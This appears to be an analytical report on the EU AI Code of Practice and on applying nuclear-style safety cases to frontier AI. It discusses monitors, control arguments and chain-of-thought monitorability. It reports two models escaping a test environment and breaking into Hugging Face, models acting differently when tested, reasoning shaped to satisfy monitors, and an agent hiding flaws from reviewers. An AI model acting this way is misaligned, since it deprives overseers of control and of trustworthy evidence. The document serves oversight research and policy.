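| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 |
| Death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 |

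The company updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These deadlines are among the easiest parts of the code to check because an official can compare two dates. It is much harder to check whether a safety margin is "appropriate", which the code defines as "suitable and necessary" for its purpose.

### How the security commitment changed

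The security commitment shows how redrafting affected what an assessor can check. It deals mainly with theft of a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards.

| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final version, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Level of protection | At least level 3 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, or an equivalent, and higher levels as the measures specify | A "Security Goal" that the company defines |
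| Attackers | Well-resourced groups not backed by a state, and insiders | Outside groups not backed by a state, insiders and any others the company expects |

The final glossary restores much of what the commitment lost when its new wording let each company set its own goal. It makes the attackers named in the text a minimum. It describes the outside group as equal to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack, with good attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. An assessor could hire a team like this to test the defences.

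An appendix also lists specific precautions, such as 256-bit encryption and a check at least every six months on who has access to the weights. A company may replace a listed precaution with another that achieves the same objective, but it must explain why in its Model Report.

The draft named RAND's levels 4 and 5 as goals above this minimum, so an assessor could have compared a company's defences with a public scale. In the final version, the company decides whether to expect attacks by a foreign state, taking account of what its models can do. The AI Office can dispute that judgement, but it can no longer cite a named level above the minimum.

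The law firm Paul, Weiss found that the final version's rules on risk frameworks were also less detailed and relied more on general principles, perhaps because the Commission hoped that companies would develop a consensus themselves.

### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller and may never build a model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter matters less to them.

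Elon Musk's company xAI called the code's copyright rules an overreach and signed only the safety and security chapter. It therefore has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's duties on copyright and transparency.

Meta refused to sign the code. In July 2025 its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The Act still applies to Meta, but the company is not part of the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs so that companies apply the code consistently. Through the taskforce, signatories can regularly discuss with their regulator what the code means.

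### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine companies until a year later (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

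The Commission can now demand documents, test models and order companies to reduce risks. It can also fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models pose systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. He describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. He concludes from the requests that the Office expects companies either to have signed the code or to have met its three chapters in another way. If he is right, the code has become a benchmark even for companies that rejected it.

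That July, two OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, the Chinese news outlet Yicai reported (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting that the Act's application to this case was unclear, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The code also covers incidents during development and throughout the rest of a model's life, and sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI had signed the code, so it appears to have been required to report to the AI Office. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the law, not for breaking a voluntary commitment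 that goes beyond it.

By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent incidents. It wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The Commission has also drafted rules of procedure for fines. Any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit for a fine, up to ten years in total, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). The steps reported so far are early ones. In an open letter that Uuk describes, campaigners and researchers urged EU leaders to follow the requests with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

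### Complaints and replies

Outside evaluation was one of the most disputed parts of the drafts. Opponents wanted it to be optional, and recommended only if a model posed additional risks, the company lacked expertise and qualified evaluators were available. The German think tank interface replied in its *Position Statement* (2025) that strict outside assessment protected the integrity of a company's safety work and would support innovation by giving people assurance. The final version keeps the requirement but excuses a company that looks for evaluators but can't find any. The chairs also narrowed the requirement to outside testing of the model, which was only one part of the systemic risk assessments that the third draft called for.

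Unlike some companies, Hugging Face was not hostile. It criticised parts of the third draft but thought much of the section on systemic risk was improving. In *EU AI Act*, it particularly welcomed the requirement for companies to be more open about how they decide to release a model.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained that the third draft was "considerably diluted" from the first. It objected to the narrower range of risks and weaker protection for whistleblowers, but welcomed changes that made outside assessment harder to avoid.

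The final version weakened protection for whistleblowers further. In the third draft, companies committed not to retaliate against workers who reported risks to the authorities. The final version describes retaliation in more detail, but lists not retaliating only as one example of a healthy risk culture. EU whistleblower law still applies, but the chairs considered existing protection limited and asked for a dedicated reporting channel, which the AI Office has since opened.

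The Ada Lovelace Institute also objected that the draft largely reproduced what companies already did or had promised to do. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the third draft with the practices of leading companies. Familiar practices are useful because companies have used them on real models, but a code that only repeated them would not raise the standard. The final version partly addresses this by often requiring the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond accepted best practice.

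The chairs worried most about what the Commission would do next. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they called their chapter the best framework of its kind in the world but asked for several related changes.

The chairs asked for a narrower scope. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that within a few years hundreds of models could pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, including many no longer among the most advanced. They also asked for regular updates, for example every two years, with emergency changes in rare cases.

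They also wanted many more staff, including 100 in the AI Office's safety unit. A year later, the evaluation unit had 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The think tank Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

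Staff numbers matter because the system depends heavily on what companies report about themselves. The signatories of the November open letter wanted the EU to be able to verify those claims, such as test results and the computing power used in training. Officials need access to the model and people who know how to test it to check the results in a Model Report.

### How the process compares with the nuclear one

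The EU code and the nuclear white paper differ most clearly in legal force. A developer can ignore the white paper without explaining itself to anyone, but a company that ignores the code still has to satisfy Article 55 and may have to explain its alternative to a regulator that can fine it. The wording reflects this difference. The white paper mostly sets out what developers "should" or "could" do, while the code sets out what signatories "will" do, although "will" adds little when it is followed by a phrase as vague as "appropriate measures".

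The nuclear authors also had much more time, with nearly three years between their first workshop and their 27-page paper. The EU chairs had nine months to write a 40-page safety chapter, and they received hundreds of responses to each draft. They could not easily have taken longer, because the legal duties began 23 days after they published the final version. A later code would have left companies with duties but no agreed way to show they had met them.

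Neither group published a mock case before finishing its text. The nuclear researchers discussed four real robots with operators and inspectors before drafting, and the safety case for the pond robot came after publication. The EU chairs could draw on frameworks that companies were already using, but doing so did not test the new wording.

In August 2025, a month after the code appeared, METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The draft is a worked example for a hypothetical company. It has placeholders for some sections, and METR warned that it might not fully follow the code. It could help a company draft its own framework, but nobody had used it to test whether two assessors would reach the same verdict on one company's evidence.

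An earlier trial might have shown that Commitment 8, on who in a company is responsible for managing risk, needed clarification. The commitment separates four jobs: overseeing the company's risk management, managing the risks, monitoring that work and providing assurance that it is adequate. In October 2026, 15 months after the code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analysed the commitment's legal meaning. It concentrates on the measure that most needed clarification, which defines the four jobs, and gives companies a detailed checklist.

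## Which assurance principles carry over to frontier AI

The nuclear, aviation and maritime texts mostly concern machines with a known job in a known place. A frontier model has no fixed job or place of use. The same model may mark homework, answer legal questions and repair a bank's software, and its developer cannot know in advance everything customers will ask it to do. Some of the older principles still work for frontier models, most need rewriting, and one fails.

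| Principle | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Define the task | Transfers in changed form | A customer can define a task, but the developer cannot list every use |
| Put an analysable governor between the AI and its actions | Transfers in changed form | Simple rules can check a payment, but not the meaning of text or code |
| Avoid opaque learning | Fails | Opaque learning is the product |
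| Use physical barriers | Transfers in changed form | Most of the barriers are software, which the model may be able to break |
| Scale the evidence to the risk | Transfers | The logic is the same, though nobody has agreed on a scale |
| Trace requirements | Transfers in changed form | Engineers can trace a rule to permissions and tests, but not to a place in the model |
| Monitor the system in use | Transfers | The need is greater than for robots, but the job is getting harder |

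### A defined task for a coding agent

Suppose a bank uses a frontier model as a coding agent to repair the software that prints customers' statements. The agent reads a fault report, edits the software and runs tests without a person directing each step.

The 2021 white paper *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* says a full task definition covers the inputs and starting conditions, the steps, the expected result, the likely causes of failure and the way to recover. A bank that uses an AI agent to repair faults can write down everything except the steps, because nobody can specify in advance how the agent will repair a fault it has not yet seen. The bank can instead limit what the agent is able to do during the repair.

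A claim that holds only under stated limits is a "constrained-based" claim, in the terms of *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026). The standard top-level claim in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) begins "While operating within its defined scope". For the bank, the claim might read:

*While it repairs the statement software, the agent can change only its own copy of the code. It cannot reach customer data or the live system, and none of its changes goes live until an engineer has approved it.*

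| Limit | What enforces it | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes only its own copy | The access rights of the agent's account | Attempts to write elsewhere from that account all fail | Someone left a password with wider rights in the code |
| No customer data | The workspace contains only invented customers | A search of the workspace before each task | An engineer pastes a real statement into a fault report |
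| No route to the live system | Network rules set outside the workspace | Attempted connections, repeated after every network change | A flaw in the software that enforces the rules |
| An engineer approves each change | The code store rejects unapproved changes, and the agent cannot approve its own | Attempts to skip approval all fail | A tired engineer approves without reading |

Recovery is simple. If the agent fails or exceeds its time limit, the bank deletes the copy and gives the fault to an engineer.

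The limit on approval depends on people, so the bank has to measure how well they review. It could plant 50 known flaws among the agent's changes. If the engineers find 45, the bank can be 95 per cent confident that they catch at least 80 per cent of similar flaws. If the agent makes 10,000 changes a year and one in 1,000 contains a serious flaw, about two of those ten flaws could go live. The bank might tolerate two faults a year in printed statements but not in its payment system, so it could not reuse the claim there.

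The planted flaws resemble honest mistakes, but an agent trying to hide a flaw would choose one that reviewers tend to miss. The bank therefore also needs testers who try to get bad code past its engineers.

When the supplier releases a new model, the bank can keep much of its evidence about access rights, because these restrict the agent however it behaves. The bank has to repeat the review tests because the new model will make different mistakes.

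The model's developer cannot make the bank's claim, because it does not control the permissions customers grant. It can recommend limits and refuse to serve customers who ignore them. If it publishes the model's weights, anyone can run the model without limits.

### Governors and barriers

The white paper requires a monitor to be simpler and easier to analyse than the component it monitors. The bank's access rules meet this requirement. A short program that blocked payments above £1,000 or to payees the customer had not approved would also meet it. An engineer could prove that the program never let such a payment through.

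No short program can tell whether a piece of code conceals a flaw or whether medical advice is sound. Developers therefore often use a second AI model to check the first. The second model may catch many mistakes, but nobody can analyse it either. If both models learned from similar data, they may also overlook the same things, much as mist could blind both the camera and the laser on the pond robot. Developers can claim some benefit from such a monitor in a safety case, but not the kind of proof intended in the white paper.

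Barriers are also harder to specify for AI models than for robots. In the 2023 nuclear sandbox, participants wanted a glovebox strong enough for every force the robot's arm could exert. The equivalent for a coding agent is a workspace that withstands every attack the model could devise. The arm's maximum force is on its data sheet, but a model's skill at breaking software has to be estimated from tests and tends to rise with each release. The escape of two OpenAI models from a test environment in July 2026 is a reason not to trust such a workspace as much as a physical barrier.

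Removing a hazard is safer than guarding against it. However clever an agent is, it cannot leak customer data from a workspace that contains none. Software barriers also do not prevent harm that occurs through a person's actions, such as when a user follows bad advice.

### Opaque learning

A frontier model developer's customers can follow the white paper's advice to avoid opaque techniques where possible, although the developer cannot. The bank could calculate interest with an ordinary program and use the model only for work that ordinary software cannot do. This matters most for uses where failure would be serious, which Adelard would leave until last.

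The related advice against learning in service is easier to follow, at least in principle, because a developer can freeze a model's weights before release. But many agents store notes from earlier tasks and read them before starting the next one, so their behaviour can change while the weights stay the same. The bank would need to control those notes as carefully as it controls the software.

### Evidence in proportion to risk

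AI companies already require stricter safeguards for more dangerous abilities. Anthropic does this through its AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind through its Critical Capability Levels. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares these with safety integrity levels, which engineers use to specify how much a safety function must reduce a risk. Industry standards define the integrity levels, whereas each AI company defines its own levels.

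The most extreme risks are hard to place on any scale. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. They suggest that the ALARP test eases this difficulty. But the test excuses developers from a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it averts, and no cost can be if that harm is infinite.

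Even with a finite figure for the harm, the test gives no usable answer. Suppose a precaution removes a one-in-a-million chance that a model kills all 8 billion people alive. On average it saves 8,000 lives, which are worth £16 billion at £2 million for each death prevented, roughly the value that British officials use. If the chance was really one in a billion, the same precaution is worth £16 million. Nobody can measure such a probability well enough to choose between the two figures.

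For smaller harms the calculation works as it does for robots, and the bank can reasonably collect less evidence for statements than for payments.

### Traceable requirements

The bank can trace the rule about customer data to the contents of the workspace and to the search that checks them. A developer can trace a rule against helping to build biological weapons through the filtering of the training data, the examples that teach the model to refuse, the filter on its answers and the tests. In the patrol robot's route planner, a few lines of code would carry out a rule, but the developer cannot point to the part of the model that does so and can only use testing to show whether the model follows the rule.

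Bloomfield also proposes recording what people understand. In a "Personal Understanding Statement", each person involved in a decision would describe their understanding of the system and its risks, so that colleagues can challenge it. An "Understanding Basis" would explain why the available understanding is enough for the decision. He derived the idea partly from a British nuclear principle that those in charge must understand the hazards. The method is still in development, but it addresses a weakness, since an executive could approve a well-indexed file of test results without being able to explain why the model refuses certain requests.

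### Monitoring that may stop working

A robot's monitor checks a speed or position against a limit. For frontier models, one of the most useful signals to monitor has been the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. A monitor can search this text for signs that the model is planning something it should not do.

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer and colleagues (2024) rated sixteen building-block arguments for a safety case on practicality, strength and how well they would suit very powerful systems. Monitoring, testbeds and "externalized reasoning", which relies on a model thinking in readable text, ranked highest, though none of the sixteen got full marks on all three scales.

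By January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, was calling models' written reasoning a fragile signal for monitoring. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers publish tests of how well their models' reasoning can be monitored. It also advises them, other things being equal, not to train the reasoning to "look nice". Such training could teach a model to write reasoning that satisfies a monitor.

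Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, drew on interviews with 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), which maps how people might lose the ability to audit models, monitor them and investigate incidents. In December 2026 the institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that oversight of frontier models was getting harder. Models were solving more hard problems without visible reasoning, and no other method could yet fully replace monitoring that reasoning.

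A safety case that relies on readable reasoning should therefore state when it would stop being valid. The developer could repeat a monitorability test before each release and withdraw the claim if the score fell below a stated level. The bank's claim about its coding agent depends less on readable reasoning, because the access rules still work if nobody can read the agent's reasoning.

### AISI's templates

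AISI made safety cases a research topic in 2024 and has published several templates and sketches that build on the work of Clymer and colleagues. One, by Goemans and colleagues (2024), covers the inability argument, which claims that a model lacks the skill to cause a certain harm. The developer describes how an attacker might use the model, chooses test tasks that stand in for the attack, specifies how to run them and connects the results to the claim.

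Suppose a developer claims that a model gives a novice no significant help in breaking into company networks. The developer sets 40 test tasks and the model completes none. With 95 per cent confidence, its true success rate on similar tasks is below about 7 per cent. But an attacker can try many targets. If each attempt had a 7 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts would be about 77 per cent. The template is useful here because it requires the developer to state how many attempts the claim allows for.

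An inability argument also stops working once a model can do the dangerous thing. The developer then needs a control argument, which claims that safeguards would hold even if the model tried to defeat them. An AISI sketch by Korbak and colleagues (2025) shows how an AI company could argue that an agent it uses internally will not leak secrets. Testers build a version of the agent that tries to leak them and run it in a copy of the workplace. The argument depends on whether the testers drew out the model's full ability, whether the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the test, and whether the developer was cautious in predicting real-world results from the test results. The bank could test its code reviewers in the same way.

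Feakins and colleagues object that this work mostly focuses on whether a finished model passes tests. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, and that tests such as firing birds at the blades are only part of the safety argument. They also found a basic fault in the cyber template, which places evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no explanation of why the evidence is enough.

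The objection applies fairly to the inability template. It is weaker against the control sketch, where the safeguards are themselves a design decision, although the sketch covers little of how the developer trained the model.

### York's BIG argument

The University of York, which developed AMLAS and SACE, has extended its methods to frontier models. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) starts from the whole system in which people use the AI. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case covers safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as fairness. An integrated case connects the ethical and social arguments to the technical ones, and a grounded case follows established safety practice, including attention to context.

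The top layer of the case is an ethical argument, followed by a SACE argument for the whole system and then an argument about the AI model. For a narrow component, the last layer is an AMLAS case, and for a general-purpose model it also has to cover hazardous abilities that nobody designed.

For an AI assistant that drafts notes of a doctor's appointments, the ethical layer would cover whether patients with strong accents get worse notes than others. The system layer would include the claim that a doctor corrects each draft before it enters the record, and the model layer would include data on how often drafts omit an allergy. The layers affect one another, because a busy clinic where doctors skim the drafts needs a better model than a quiet one.

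Feakins and colleagues, who also work at York, sketched a case for the most severe risks. The top claim is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The case then covers two hazardous events, deceptive behaviour by the model and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, the developer presents controls applied during development, at deployment and afterwards. In the weapons example, the developer trains the model to refuse, adds a further safeguard because that training is imperfect, and names a "risk owner" who accepts the remaining risk. The sketch shows where evidence should go, but not how much evidence would justify accepting that risk.

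The main difficulty in applying York's assurance principles to frontier AI is that they rely on context. York researchers Feakins, Habli and Morgan acknowledge in *What's Your Context* (2025) that the way developers build general-purpose models can be too complex for established methods, which assume a particular context. For example, a clinic that uses such a model knows its patients but cannot inspect how the model was trained, and the developer has never seen the clinic.

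### Bloomfield and Rushby's dependability view

Assessors of systems such as flight controls expect a nearly complete understanding of any critical component. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, updated June 2025), Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of SRI International, who come from this field, consider such understanding infeasible for AI. They conclude that designers should trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with layers of simpler guards, some of which engineers can assure by conventional means.

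Suppose an AI assistant prepares payments for a bank's customers and gets one in 100 wrong. A conventional guard checks the payee and the amount, and lets a forbidden payment through no more than once in 10,000 attempts. The safety case relies only on the guard's failure rate and assumes nothing about the assistant. A better assistant would inconvenience customers less often but would not change the safety claim.

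In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) describe the aim as "safe use of AI" and criticise the shift towards "safe AI". *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) had already brought the lessons of critical systems to AISI's conference on frontier safety frameworks.

The main objection is that many guards need AI themselves. A self-driving car has to recognise a cyclist to avoid one, and a filter for dangerous advice has to interpret the advice. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and treat their approach as one end of a range. They suggest using diverse designs and narrower operating conditions to reduce the trust such guards require. That helps with the payment assistant, but much less with a chatbot whose only output is text and whose users may ask about anything.

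### Evaluators inside the companies

The AI companies hold most of the evidence these cases would need. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of the evaluator METR access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

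OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Unlike bank examiners, who have legal powers, these evaluators depend on agreements with the companies they assess. In November, METR published an assessment based on internal data of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers can see METR's conclusion but have to trust its reading of the evidence. Even so, the public learns more this way than from most nuclear safety cases.

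Evaluators with close access to a company may also come to see problems as the company does, a risk known as cultural capture. METR works inside both companies, so it can compare them, but the public then depends on the judgement of one small organisation.

### Which laws could give the principles force

AISI can publish templates but cannot require companies to use them. Outside the EU, American states have gone furthest towards binding duties. The dates and duties below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and, for the Illinois audits, from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

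| State law | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

The New York law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That is less than 0.2 per cent of any covered developer's annual revenue, so companies may worry more about bad publicity.

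California's law could turn a voluntary principle into a duty, because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes. If a company writes that it will repeat its monitorability tests before every release, it breaks the law by skipping one, but a company that promises only to "consider appropriate monitoring" faces little legal risk. Companies therefore have an incentive to make vague promises unless someone outside the company supplies firmer wording and customers or officials notice when it is missing.

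The Illinois audits, the first that any state has required of large frontier developers, could supply that pressure. Their value will depend on what auditors compare a company's conduct against. If they use only the company's own framework, they will pass a company that promised little, as long as it kept those promises. If they also have a checkable principle, such as the bank's claim about access rights, they could ask for records of failed login attempts. Auditors who compete for customers will also face the temptation that worried respondents to the Workboat Code consultation.

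### Does the comparison with nuclear safety mislead?

Nuclear engineers know the physics of a reactor and can list most of the ways its cooling might fail, but Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which hazardous events a safety case for frontier AI should cover. A model may also detect a test and behave differently, whereas a reactor behaves the same whether or not it is being inspected. Reactors stay on their licensed sites for decades, but millions of people may be using a new model within days of its release, and its successor may arrive before anyone has finished the safety case.

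According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A person whose job is to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for reasons why it is not. Safety cases can miss serious hazards, as the one for the Nimrod aircraft did before its crash.

Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt has described "paper safety", a failing that safety engineers have long criticised in their own field. They propose building the case from the first design decisions, so that it records risks the developer found and reduced along the way. They add that safety cases now cover healthcare, tall buildings and cars that use machine learning, so the method is not specific to nuclear power. They accept that some tools will not transfer, and expect formal methods to be hard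 to apply to large general-purpose models. But they argue that a company that uses the name "safety case" without the methods loses its reason for citing the industries that made the name respectable.

The reply justifies the method more than it justifies the confidence people place in it. Nuclear power's safety record also owes a great deal to slow change, known hazards and a regulator that can refuse a licence, and a frontier developer has none of these. The comparison is therefore misleading if it leads people to expect the same degree of assurance from a frontier safety case as from a reactor's.

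The nuclear principle that transfers best is to give no credit to a component whose reliability nobody can demonstrate. Under that rule, the bank could use its coding agent on printed statements, because the safety claim would rely on access limits and human review, but it could not let the same model run payments unsupervised. A chatbot open to the public has few conventional safeguards, so its developer has to argue that the model itself will behave well, and no older industry has a tested way to show that.
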